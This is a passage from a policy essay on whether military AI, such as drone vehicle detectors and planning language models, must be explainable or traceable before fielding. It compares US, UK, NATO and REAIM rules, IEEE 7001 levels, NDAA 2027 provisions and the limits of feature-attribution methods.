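|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle | AI "will be developed and deployed" so that personnel have "an appropriate understanding" | The Department of Defense | Auditable methods, data sources and design documents | It specifies no stop | It names nobody |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons "will be designed" to allow appropriate human judgment | The Department of Defense, for weapon systems only | Verification and realistic testing, plus senior review for most autonomous weapons | Yes, where senior review applies and approval is refused | The Deputy Secretary, for the senior reviews, in urgent military need |
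| JSP 936 | Systems and outputs "must be appropriately understood" | All ministry staff; suppliers "should" share the work | Enough to satisfy the official who owns the risk | Not automatically | The clause on exceptions names no official but requires a risk assessment |
| NATO principle | Applications "will be appropriately understandable and transparent" | NATO and its members, politically | Verification, assessment and validation by NATO or the member state | No | Each member decides for itself |
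| REAIM Blueprint | Personnel "should be able to adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" outputs | Endorsing states, politically | None specified | No | No waiver is needed |

Most of these texts use an adjective or adverb to describe the understanding they require, instead of setting a pass mark. The Americans ask for "appropriate" understanding, the British and NATO for "appropriately" understood or understandable systems, and the REAIM states for personnel who "adequately" understand. The ICRC uses "sufficiently" in the same way. Such flexible wording has a good reason, since a payroll program and a missile don't call for the same level of understanding. But someone has to decide what is appropriate for a particular system before testers can fail it, and these phrases leave that decision to the people who want to field the system.

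The texts also differ on what people have to understand. Directive 3000.09 goes beyond the 2020 principle by calling for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant ...". For the truck detector, an engineer could arguably comply by explaining how image-recognition networks work in general and where the training photographs came from. The phrase does not clearly require anyone to explain why the detector labelled a particular truck a military vehicle. Another provision requires the operator's screen to be readily understandable to trained operators, which may mean only that they can read the display.

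Of the five, Directive 3000.09 has the clearest power to stop a weapon, through its senior reviews. Congress has been tightening its oversight of the exceptions. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes three steps in successive annual defence laws. The law for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, and the law for 2025 requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The law for 2026 requires unclassified written notice of each waiver within 30 days, stating the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and its expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon still does not have to tell Congress if a waiver continues beyond its expected end.

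The duty to notify does not prevent a waiver, but it makes one politically harder to grant. The directive may also change. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Secretary of Defense to update it within 90 days and then review it every year.

The 2026 law also creates a possible way to enforce the softer "traceable" principle. By June 2027, a Pentagon team must produce a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering development documents, testing procedures and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. However, Congress set no performance thresholds, and a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A targeting tool with sixty trained users may therefore go unassessed, as Basumallik and colleagues worry. Many of the assessments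 will also come after fielding, because they cover systems already in use.

The UK MoD directive covers much more software. It lists object detection for reconnaissance, which describes the truck detector almost exactly, and decision-support tools that develop courses of action. Staff must apply the rules from the outset of any new development and at every stage until disposal. For AI already in service, they "should" comply as far as possible.

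The ministry accepts in JSP 936 that some AI applications may not be able to meet some of its requirements. In that case the project must assess and manage the extra risk, so an opaque detector doesn't fail automatically. For components with a major risk or worse, the ministry expects a recorded rationale for choosing AI over existing technology, agreed at the appropriate level of its governance chain. This makes it harder for a team to field an opaque system without a senior person knowing, but that person can still approve it.

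One of the British duties is easy to test. Staff must clearly label any product they made with the help of AI, including images. A reconnaissance photograph in which the detector has boxed the truck must therefore carry a notice that AI was used. A commander who sees the notice knows what kind of error to look for, though not whether the box is right.

NATO's principle commits the allies politically but gives the alliance no power to stop a member from fielding a system. Verification may take place at NATO level, at national level or both, so two allies could apply different tests to the same drone. In 2023, a NATO review board began work on a certification standard that could narrow such differences if members adopt it.

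Of the documents in the table, the REAIM Blueprint describes explainability in the most demanding terms but uses the weakest verb. It says that relevant personnel "should" be able to explain and trace the outputs themselves. The endorsing states added that efforts to improve explainability and traceability need to continue, which reads like an admission that they couldn't yet meet the standard. Sixty governments can agree on a demanding aim more easily when missing it has no consequences.

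### Grading transparency: IEEE 7001

Rule-writers could use IEEE 7001-2021, the IEEE's transparency standard, to replace "appropriate" with a number. It provides a scale for transparency, one of the requirements a team can identify by following IEEE 7000.

The standard sets a separate transparency scale, from 0 (none) to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, certification bodies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. There is no overall score, so a system can rate 4 for investigators and 1 for bystanders. A buyer can use the scales to specify the level a new system must reach, and an assessor can use them to check an existing one.

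*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard's levels for users. Level 1 is documentation of how the system behaves, with example scenarios. Level 2 adds interactive training. At Level 3, the user can ask the system for a brief, immediate explanation of what it has just done. At Level 4, the user can ask what it would do in a given situation. At Level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts to what the user needs to know.

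An army that asked for Level 2 in its vehicle detector would receive a simulator. The drone's operator would practise over farm tracks and army camps, at noon and at dusk, and learn when the box tends to appear. A tester could check that the simulator covers the conditions in the contract. The army might add its own requirement, for example that trainees correctly predict the detector's response in 45 of 50 new scenes. No one would need to look inside the network, and an operator trained this way might well discover the canvas problem for herself.

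For Level 3, the supplier would have to add a "why?" button. When the operator presses it, the screen might highlight the load bed and report that its shape contributed most to the score. A tester can easily confirm that the button works and that the answer appears within, say, two seconds, but finding out whether the answer is true is much harder. The drafters did think of this, since they define transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour. But a level describes the kind of function the system must provide and includes no method for measuring an explanation's faithfulness. A supplier could install a button that gives plausible false answers and claim Level 3, and the buyer would need a separate test to catch it.

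That single step takes the army from predictability, which it knows roughly how to test, to explainability, which it may not know how to test. Level 4 partly returns to predictability, so a higher level does not necessarily bring deeper insight into the model. For the commander in the valley, knowing what the system would do over a row of farm trucks would have been more useful than any account of the last detection. An army might reasonably specify Level 2 for operators and a higher level for investigators, who have more time.

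Like IEEE 7000, the standard is voluntary, but a contract can require "Level 2 for operators before the second field trial". Unlike "appropriately understood", that is a requirement a supplier can fail.

### The American defence bill for 2027

The US Senate has made the most concrete recent attempt to write such requirements into law. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and because members treat it as essential, it often includes rules that would fail on their own. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 by 18 votes to 9.

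According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the relevant sections would require autonomous weapons to let human operators supervise them, intervene and end an engagement. The weapons would also have to include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give their controllers adequate monitoring data and "maintain records of target selection data and logic". The committee would turn the directive's review process into law, set criteria for verification and testing, and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds, would check that the weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt.

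Both parties supported the text. It largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the committee's draft. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a related provision from Senator Mark Kelly, meant to keep human authority over lethal force. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technologies, so its members evidently did not see the safeguards as an obstacle to adoption.

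The scope of the duty to keep records depends on what "logic" means. For a warship's defence gun, the logic is a rule about speed and heading, and the navy can keep a copy of it. The truck detector has no such rule. On a narrow reading, its supplier would need to provide only traceability, which engineers know how to do. It would store the image, the model version, the settings and the score so that an investigator could run the same detection again. A broad reading would require explainability, meaning a record of why the network gave this truck that score, and nobody could comply without a faithful method of explanation. The Pentagon would probably prefer the narrow reading, and Congress could settle the matter by defining the word.

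The committee wrote one rule that needs no such interpretation, which would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The rule does not use the word "appropriate" or specify a level of understanding. It is narrow, because it would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill.

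Another weakness is that the Senate version, as Basumallik and colleagues note, does not directly address the directive's waiver process. It is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still waive a review once the standards behind it became law.

The House bill would instead give the Pentagon a year to rewrite its own policy (Section 1513 in the House Armed Services Committee's summary). The new policy would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. That would help an investigator find the person responsible, but not the reason for the machine's choice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the committee also wanted the directive to cover mission planning and target selection, which would include the language model that recommends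 targets to an officer. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that it would be a "big change".

The Senate committee's bill then stalled when a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared a bill from the full House with one from a Senate committee. That month, the Center for American Progress urged members of Congress to include firm limits in the final law (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

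A new version followed on 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which negotiators usually write when the two chambers have agreed on a common text. Several provisions on testing and autonomy appear in its first two titles, which cover procurement and research:

- an improved "alternative test and evaluation pathway" for certain programmes, under the same heading as in the Senate committee's bill;
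- a repository for test and evaluation, with regional test hubs;
- deputy directors for the operational test office and the availability of its annual reports;
- operational autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels.

None of the headings in those two titles mentions records of target selection. The negotiators may still have kept the idea, because the Senate committee had placed its rules much later in the bill. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), Section 1647 concerns policy on autonomous weapons and the acquisition of AI, and Section 1653 concerns human oversight of the use of force. Two neighbouring sections, on the sources behind AI outputs and on an AI "bill of materials", also appear from their headings to concern traceability. Whether these four sections survived is unconfirmed. The committee's June wording is therefore good evidence of what senators from both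 parties would accept, but it does not establish a legal requirement.

### What the UN decision leaves open

International rules are further off. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. In 2023, the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General had asked states to finish a binding treaty by 2026.

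The governments did not decide whether the result will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If they prevail, the outcome may closely resemble the REAIM Blueprint, with demanding language but no way to stop a weapon from being fielded.

Even a binding text might not require explanations. The negotiators could adopt the ICRC's test and prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. They would then have to define "sufficiently" or leave each state to decide what it means. They could instead limit targets, areas and durations, which a commander can check without knowing anything about the model. The mandate concerns autonomous weapons, so the rules may not cover software that recommends a target and leaves the decision to an officer.

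## The case against requiring explanations before fielding

Opponents of requiring explanations make two arguments. Some, including Wood, hold that soldiers need to predict what a system will do but can manage without knowing why it does it. Others hold that any delay, whatever its purpose, leads to deaths and lost military advantage. These arguments can lead to opposite advice, because Wood wants soldiers to train for a long time with one system, while the advocates of speed want to replace systems often.

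### Wood's argument for prediction over explanation

Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith, reviewing their weapons for legality and setting targeting software cautiously, so that it errs towards missing enemy vehicles rather than marking civilian ones. This is a large assumption, because supporters want a binding rule partly for programmes where commercial or political pressure overrides good faith.

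He begins with the many autonomous weapons that usually contain no AI, such as a warship's defence gun. Soldiers have to know when such a weapon will work and when it is likely to cause an accident. Ordinary weapons training teaches them this without turning them into engineers. Requiring explainable AI for these weapons would add nothing.

Other weapons use AI simple enough for engineers to explain easily. Still others use opaque AI for tasks where Wood thinks a mistake is unlikely to hurt the wrong person. His example is a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that trained software to fly fighter jets in close combat. In its AlphaDogfight Trials, the software reliably outperformed human pilots in several areas. Some of its decisions are almost certainly opaque, but a dogfight offers few chances to hit the wrong target. This holds for the flying itself, but someone must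 still decide beforehand that the other aircraft is hostile.

This leaves opaque AI in jobs where errors matter, such as the truck detector. If the detector guides an unsupervised weapon, nobody is there to read an explanation. The supplier could explain the detector's behaviour in advance, but a full explanation would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light that might affect a score, which would make it too long to use. A shorter one might omit a factor that turns out to matter in use.

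If someone does supervise the weapon, the explanation has to be right and quick to read. Wood repeats a warning from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin about heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced a score. For one photograph of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". A supervisor who saw only the husky map might well have found it convincing. A fuller explanation would take longer to read than combat allows, and soldiers might need training in computer science to follow it.

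Engineers do have the time, and Wood thinks explanations are almost certain to help them. With explanations, they can find out what a model has wrongly learned, or diagnose it faster after it goes wrong. He would build explanations in for them as far as possible.

That concession limits his argument. A condition on fielding applies while engineers and testers still have the system, which is one of the times he finds explanations most useful. He gives good reasons not to require a "why?" button on the operator's screen, but they don't count against requiring the supplier to investigate, before release, which features its detector relies on and to hand over the findings.

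Wood finally argues that explanations can do harm. An army whose systems come with explanations may conclude that anyone with general AI training can switch between them, and cut the training on each one. Officials may also treat an explanation function as proof that a system is fit to field, which Wood calls an ethical "check box". He cites the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser whose crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Engineers could in principle have explained how the ship's combat system worked, but Wood blames the disaster on overconfidence in the system, a poor interface and bad communication between units.

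The case shows that people can misuse an explainable system with terrible results. But the complaint about the interface suggests that a clearer account of what the system had measured might have stopped the crew.

### Handlers and their dogs

Wood bases his alternative to explanation on military dogs, which are also opaque because nobody can read their reasons, but whose handlers can usually predict what they will do. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy. One means that Buddy thinks there might be food nearby. Another, slightly faster, means that Buddy knows there is food and hopes to reach it first, so Wood has to put him on the lead before he eats something poisonous. Wood could describe the difference to a stranger, but "faster" means little to someone who has never seen Buddy sniff at his normal speed. An animal psychologist may know far more than Wood about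 why dogs behave as they do and still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

He therefore wants each AI combat system, or small group of linked systems, to have a dedicated handler, ideally one who trains alongside it during development. The handler learns when to rely on the system, when it may surprise her, and when it will predictably misbehave. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) develops this "humans-as-handlers" approach and warns that a model with explanations can be just as opaque in practice as one without them.

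*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* also argues that reliability depends on the task and the user, so it makes little sense to call a weapon reliable in general. An army could therefore release the drone only to crews who have passed a test of predicting what it will detect.

Wood admits that animals and machines differ in many ways, and some of the differences matter here. A handler sees at once whether the dog has found food. The drone's operator may never learn whether a truck marked by the detector was really military, so after a year she could trust the detector more without having become any better at using it. A dog's mistake also affects only that dog's work, whereas an army may load the same detector onto a thousand drones, which will all react to canvas in the same way on the same day.

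Handlers also keep their dogs for years, while a supplier can replace the detector overnight. Suppose the old and new versions each label 970 of 1,000 test scenes correctly. If they fail on completely different scenes, the update has changed 60 answers without changing the accuracy figure. An operator who had learned where to distrust the old version would then distrust the new one in the wrong places. The army can catch this without explaining either model, by running both on the same scenes and listing every answer that changed. The operator then needs time to practise on the new version.

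### What a commander has to know

Wood returned to the problem with Andrew Rebera in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (July 2026). They start from the default that, other things being equal, a commander should not use an opaque system. She should first check whether a human subordinate or a system that follows fixed rules could do the job.

On this argument, judgement is a limited supply that fatigue and overload run down. For example, a commander facing an enemy that is massing forces can handle the present threats but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She might let an opaque system sort surveillance data, or launch interceptors against incoming missiles and drones, to save her judgement for harder decisions. If she still has plenty of judgement left at the end of the day, she delegated more than she needed to.

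An army could not use this rule as a condition of fielding. Wood and Rebera stress that good judgement is hard to measure, and their rule requires a tired person to assess how tired she is. They answer that her superiors should take the choice away from anyone unfit to make it. But she decides after fielding, when, as Boothby argues, she is entitled to assume that her state has already checked the system.

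Limits on where and when a system operates can contain its mistakes. But Wood and Rebera hold that a commander needs at least a minimal understanding of how the system functions, what mistakes it might make and how serious they would be to set those limits, and should not deploy it without that understanding. They also warn that opacity may prevent users from learning which mistakes are possible, and that if engineers retrain a model every few weeks or months, the version under review may be obsolete before the review is finished. They think explainability can help commanders set limits, along with institutional rules and good character.

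This position is closer to the supporters' than Wood's was in 2024. The commander sending a drone over the valley on market day could have met the standard with a short list of known failures, including that the system marks canvas-covered farm trucks as military. A supplier can list that failure without explaining the whole network, if someone has discovered it.

### Whether predictions carry over

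Testers can adjust for a mission that only mixes familiar conditions in new proportions, such as more fog. The difficulty is with scenes unlike any in the trials. Let *e* be the error rate in tested conditions and *u* the share of the mission's scenes that are new in a way that matters to the detector. On those, the detector may always be right or always be wrong, so the overall error rate *E* can lie anywhere in this range:

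(1 − *u*) × *e* ≤ *E* ≤ (1 − *u*) × *e* + *u*

If the detector errs on 3% of familiar scenes and a fifth of the scenes in its mission are unfamiliar, its overall error rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 22.4%. More trials on familiar scenes would barely narrow that range.

Wood accepts that training can't cover every environment, angle and kind of weather. His reply about the soldier in the tunnels applies here too, and to dogs. But people can often tell when a situation is new to a dog, because they hear the explosions and see the smoke too. The valley on market day might look ordinary to an operator who has flown over a hundred valleys. It is unusual only in the feature the detector reacts to, and she doesn't know what that feature is. She can't estimate *u* without some idea of which features the model uses.

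*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that in modern machine learning, small changes to an input can produce chaotic changes in the output, and that there is typically no formal theory that guarantees how a model will behave. Two scenes that look alike to a person may therefore get very different scores. The framework recommends extensive trials across many scenarios, including hostile ones, and treats explainability as a way of controlling some risks and diagnosing failures.

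Decoys make matters worse because an average error rate holds only if nobody is deliberately choosing the hard cases. An enemy who captures a drone can try netting, paint and canvas until the detector makes a mistake, then disguise a whole column of vehicles the same way. The army should try this on its own detector first. A red team, meaning staff who play the enemy, can find weaknesses by trial and error without any explanation of the model. But if an explanation suggested that the detector relied on the load bed, the team could test that by throwing a canvas sheet over a farm truck. Even an imperfect explanation is useful here, because the test shows whether it was right.

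Wood is right that image detectors should pass or fail based on prediction, but he underrates how much explanation can help testers work out what to predict.

### Plans have no error rate

Prediction is a much weaker guide for judging language models that draft plans. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, agrees that reliability is enough for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can, at least in principle, check the vehicle and retrain the model if it was wrong. They can't check a forecast of the enemy's intentions this way, since the best available plan may still fail and a successful one may have relied on a coincidence in the data.

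Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. Without a right answer, a tester can't calculate an error rate. Pfaff also cites a warning that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. Experiments on over-trust have examined this problem.

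He wants staffs instead to keep judging how well the whole team of people and machines fits its surroundings, and does not ask for explanations of the model. Staffs would judge whether the team notices what matters, offers plausible accounts of the situation, and revises them after feedback. A staff officer can do some of this from the written plan. If a language model recommends the northern road because the bridge on the southern one is down, she can check the bridge and the reasoning without knowing what happened inside the model. But she can't tell from the plan which reports the model ignored, or whether a false one changed the recommendation. A record of the documents the model drew on would help her more than additional reasons, however fluent.

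### The argument from speed

The second argument applies to any condition that takes time, not just a requirement for explanations. Goussac and Boulanin trace it to a mismatch between AI and procurement systems built for hardware. The US Air Force's F-35 programme began in the mid-1990s and delivered its first aircraft in 2011. By contrast, representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology companies, told British MPs that AI firms measure product timelines in weeks or months.

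Ukraine has the most urgent need to field weapons quickly. It was short of tanks and artillery, so it turned to cheap drones, and when Russian jamming cut the links between drones and pilots, it adopted drones that can carry out part of an attack on their own. Such an advantage can disappear within months as the enemy finds countermeasures, so a drone might no longer be useful by the end of a six-month review. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation has said it does not intend to propose any regulation of AI in defence.

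The United States and Britain have drawn on Ukraine's experience without facing the same emergency. Washington's main concern is China. The US Replicator initiative, announced in August 2023, aimed to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, using a form of contract that bypasses the usual federal purchasing rules. Britain now allows at most five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. It also plans to have a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from hours to minutes.

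Goussac and Boulanin add two reasons for caution. Companies that sell to armed forces have lobbied hard for faster procurement, and a lack of precise information makes it difficult to judge how much AI has contributed in recent wars. It is easy to believe that delay leads to more deaths in Ukraine, but this is harder to establish for a country at peace.

### The January strategy and the June order

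A memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 makes the bluntest case for speed. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, adopts the principle that "speed wins" and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here presumably means how closely an AI system does what its users want. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them.

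Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. His list of possible blockers includes test and evaluation, certification and contracting. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called such barriers "operational risks". Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, although Hegseth did not mention the directive. The Senate committee's proposal to turn the directive's reviews into law would have prevented the board from waiving them.

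The memo also redefines "Responsible AI". Under the 2020 principles, the term included traceability, reliability and human responsibility. Hegseth promises to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". His main demands are that models give objectively truthful answers, without "ideological 'tuning'", and that suppliers not restrict lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days to start writing "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, and told the department's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. He neither repeated nor repealed the "traceable" principle, so staff have to work out how far it still applies.

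President Trump's order of 5 June, published as the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also covers the intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, a change that Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. A harsher response from the privacy group EPIC, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

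The order's safeguards require AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and require agencies to test them. Officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods and set up an AI curriculum for staff. The White House defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is hard to meet because trials reveal little about those conditions. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. The published text does not mention explainability, traceability or auditability.

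One clause still comes close to requiring traceability. It requires the government to ensure that no company can materially modify a system troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. Officials can't enforce that unless they know which version is running and can compare it with the one they approved.

Wood would probably welcome the emphasis on testing and training, but the 30-day target is very hard to reconcile with his idea of handlers. An officer who needs three months to learn a model's habits may find it replaced by a newer model after one month.

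### How much delay is worth it

A rough calculation shows when the case for speed is strong. Suppose that a system saves *s* lives a month once it is in service, that a condition would prevent *r* wrongful deaths a month, and that the system serves for *m* months. Meeting the condition delays fielding by *d* months. The condition saves more lives than it costs if

*d* < (*r* × *m*) / *s*.

Suppose a system saves four soldiers a month, and requiring explanations before fielding it prevents one wrongful death every two months. If the system serves for two years, a delay of up to three months is worthwhile. If the enemy makes it useless after six months, the limit falls to about three weeks. By this reasoning, Ukraine's impatience makes sense.

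The calculation treats soldiers saved and civilians killed as interchangeable, which the law of war does not. Nobody knows *r* or *s* before fielding, either, and the people who estimate them usually want the system. But it does make clear that an objection about speed has no force against a condition that adds no time. Work adds time only if fielding has to wait for it:

| Condition | When people can do the work | Likely delay to fielding |
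|---|---|---|
| Storing each detection with its model version | While engineers build the software | Little, if the specification asked for it |
| Documents on training data and design | As the engineers go along | Little, unless someone has to reconstruct them later |
| Access for outside reviewers | During contract negotiations | Some, if the supplier guards its trade secrets |
| Legal review | From early design onwards | Some, because reviewers need test results |
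| Independent tests in each condition | Once a working version exists | Yes, though less for updates if the army reuses its test scenes |
| Operator training | Once the system's behaviour has settled | Yes, though it can overlap with field trials |
| A faithful explanation of every output | After a research advance, for some models | Nobody can give a date |

The entries are rough, and the first would be harder to meet on a small drone with little storage than on a warship, but the complaint about delay applies far more to the last row than to the first two. Hegseth's own strategy supports this reading, because it orders programme managers to obtain documentation of each system's interfaces that is detailed enough for another company to connect its software without the main contractor's help. The Department of War evidently believes that suppliers can write documents and still move fast.

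Some conditions might even save time. Goussac and Boulanin argue that if governments published their expectations for error rates, documentation and testing, suppliers could design for them from the start, and both sides would spend less time exchanging requests. In November 2025 Britain's defence ministry launched a pilot "AI Model Arena", a standard platform for measuring models' performance, robustness and security, which could save each programme from having to build its own.

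### What both camps accept

Supporters and opponents of an explanation requirement agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Both want rigorous testing and trained operators. Wood relies on testing to make opaque systems predictable, and the White House orders it, but Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the barriers, which raises some doubt about how rigorous testing will be under pressure. Wood also asks for far more training than a new curriculum is likely to provide, and the ministers and generals who endorse training in principle would have to pay for the handlers' time.

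Wood's approach and the June order also both depend on some records. Wood's troubleshooters can't diagnose an error a detector made last week unless someone saved the image and recorded the model version, and the order's ban on unapproved changes can't be applied without knowing which version was approved. The remaining disagreement is over who can read the records. Supporters of auditability want a reviewer from outside the programme to have access, which neither Wood nor the White House asks for.

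## Can current methods show why a model produced an output?

An army can require a faithful explanation only if someone can supply one and someone else can check it. Software can produce an explanation for almost any model, but checking whether it is faithful is hard because nobody has a list of a learned model's true reasons to compare it with. Researchers therefore check indirectly, by changing, for example, part of an image or a sentence of written reasoning and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

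### Models built to be read

For a warship's defence gun, the rule and the measurements it used explain why the gun fired. If it fired because an object was closing at 300 metres a second on a heading towards the ship, an engineer can feed the stored speed and heading back into the rule and get the same result. The explanation could be wrong only if the ship ran different code from the documented version, or if the stored figures differ from those the rule received.

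Some learned models are readable too, such as a short list of if-then rules or a formula that adds up points. They suit problems with a few measured quantities, but a photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and none of them means much on its own.

Concept bottleneck models are a compromise for images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes how these models route their computation through concepts that people chose beforehand. For the truck detector, the designers might list "wheels", "load bed", "canvas cover" and "gun barrel". One stage scores each concept, and the next works out the label from those scores alone. A tester can overwrite a score, such as setting "gun barrel" to zero, and see whether the label changes.

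The second stage is therefore easy to explain. The first stage is still an ordinary network, so it may give "load bed" a score of 0.9 because it is responding to canvas. The designers also have to choose every concept in advance, so the list will omit any fault they didn't imagine. Some newer versions let extra information bypass the concepts to regain accuracy, but then the concepts no longer fully explain the label.

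Other designers restrict a model's structure instead of its vocabulary, for example by allowing few connections between its parts. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes a related approach with an image classifier that produces its heat map from its own patch-by-patch computation. The paper reports that scrambling the classifier's learned weights, a standard check, changed the maps a great deal, as it should if they depend on what the model has learned.

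### Heat maps for ordinary image networks

Most image detectors are not built to be read, so any explanation has to come afterwards. The usual kind is feature attribution, which divides the credit for a score among parts of the input. On an image the result is a heat map, also called a saliency map. Engineers compute the credit in several ways:

- Gradient methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly.
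- Masking methods hide parts of the image and record how the score responds.
- Shapley methods, which come from game theory, treat the parts as players joining a team one by one. Each part's credit is the average amount it adds over every possible order of joining.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a submarine officer who sees a boat that the software can't classify as civilian or military. The scenario is fictional, but the engineers ran a real classifier on a photograph they chose of a whaling ship. The classifier gave 28% to "training ship", which they count as fairly civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat". A masking method showed that the ship's harpoon had raised the military score and that its rigging had raised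 the civilian score.

Heat maps work best when a person can recognise what they highlight. If the map for an image labelled "patrol boat" highlights a harpoon, for example, a person can zoom in, recognise the harpoon and discount it. But the map still shows only where the evidence was. A tester could check it by painting out the harpoon and seeing whether the score for "patrol boat" falls.

### One detection, three explanations

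Attribution has a less visible weakness, which a very small detector makes plain. Suppose it looks for a heat cue, *x*₁, and a shape cue, *x*₂, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. It fires only when both are present:

*f* = *x*₁ · *x*₂

Suppose a drone with this detector fires on a tractor with a hot engine. Both cues are present, so *f* = 1, and an investigator wants to know how much each contributed. The Shapley method needs a baseline, which is a reference input that represents a cue as "absent".

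The baseline is (0,0), meaning no heat and no shape. Whichever cue is added first contributes 0, because the other is still missing, and the second contributes 1. Averaged over the two orders, each cue gets 0.5.

Now suppose the baseline is (0,1), a cold object that already has the right shape. Heat adds 1 whichever cue is replaced first, and shape adds 0 because replacing the shape cue with its baseline value changes nothing.

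| Baseline | Credit to heat | Credit to shape |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0): no heat, no shape | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0,1): no heat, right shape | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0): heat, wrong shape | 0 | 1 |

The detector, the tractor and the arithmetic are the same in every row. The detector would not fire at a bonfire, since *f*(1,0) = 0. An investigator who saw only the second row could wrongly conclude that it ignores shape and would fire at one, and might then blame the supplier for a fault the weapon doesn't have. Hiding the engine's heat would cut the score to zero, but an investigator could misread the first row as showing that the score would only halve.

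Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that an explanation depends on the version of the Shapley method as well as the baseline. The many versions that engineers use give very different results, and some assign credit to features that the model never uses. A neutral baseline would help, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that there may not be one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about tables of data, where choosing zero, the mean or the median as the baseline can fundamentally change the explanation. Images pose the same difficulty. In a thermal picture that displays heat as brightness, for example, black pixels represent a cold surface rather than an absence of information.

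### How heat maps fared in tests

A heat map can also look right without depending on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in two ways. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the map after each step. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both tests.

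Plain gradients and a popular method called Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because they produced nearly the same map after the researchers had erased everything the network had learned. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes in any picture. With Integrated Gradients, the numbers changed but a bird's outline remained visible, so a person judging by eye could easily have been misled.

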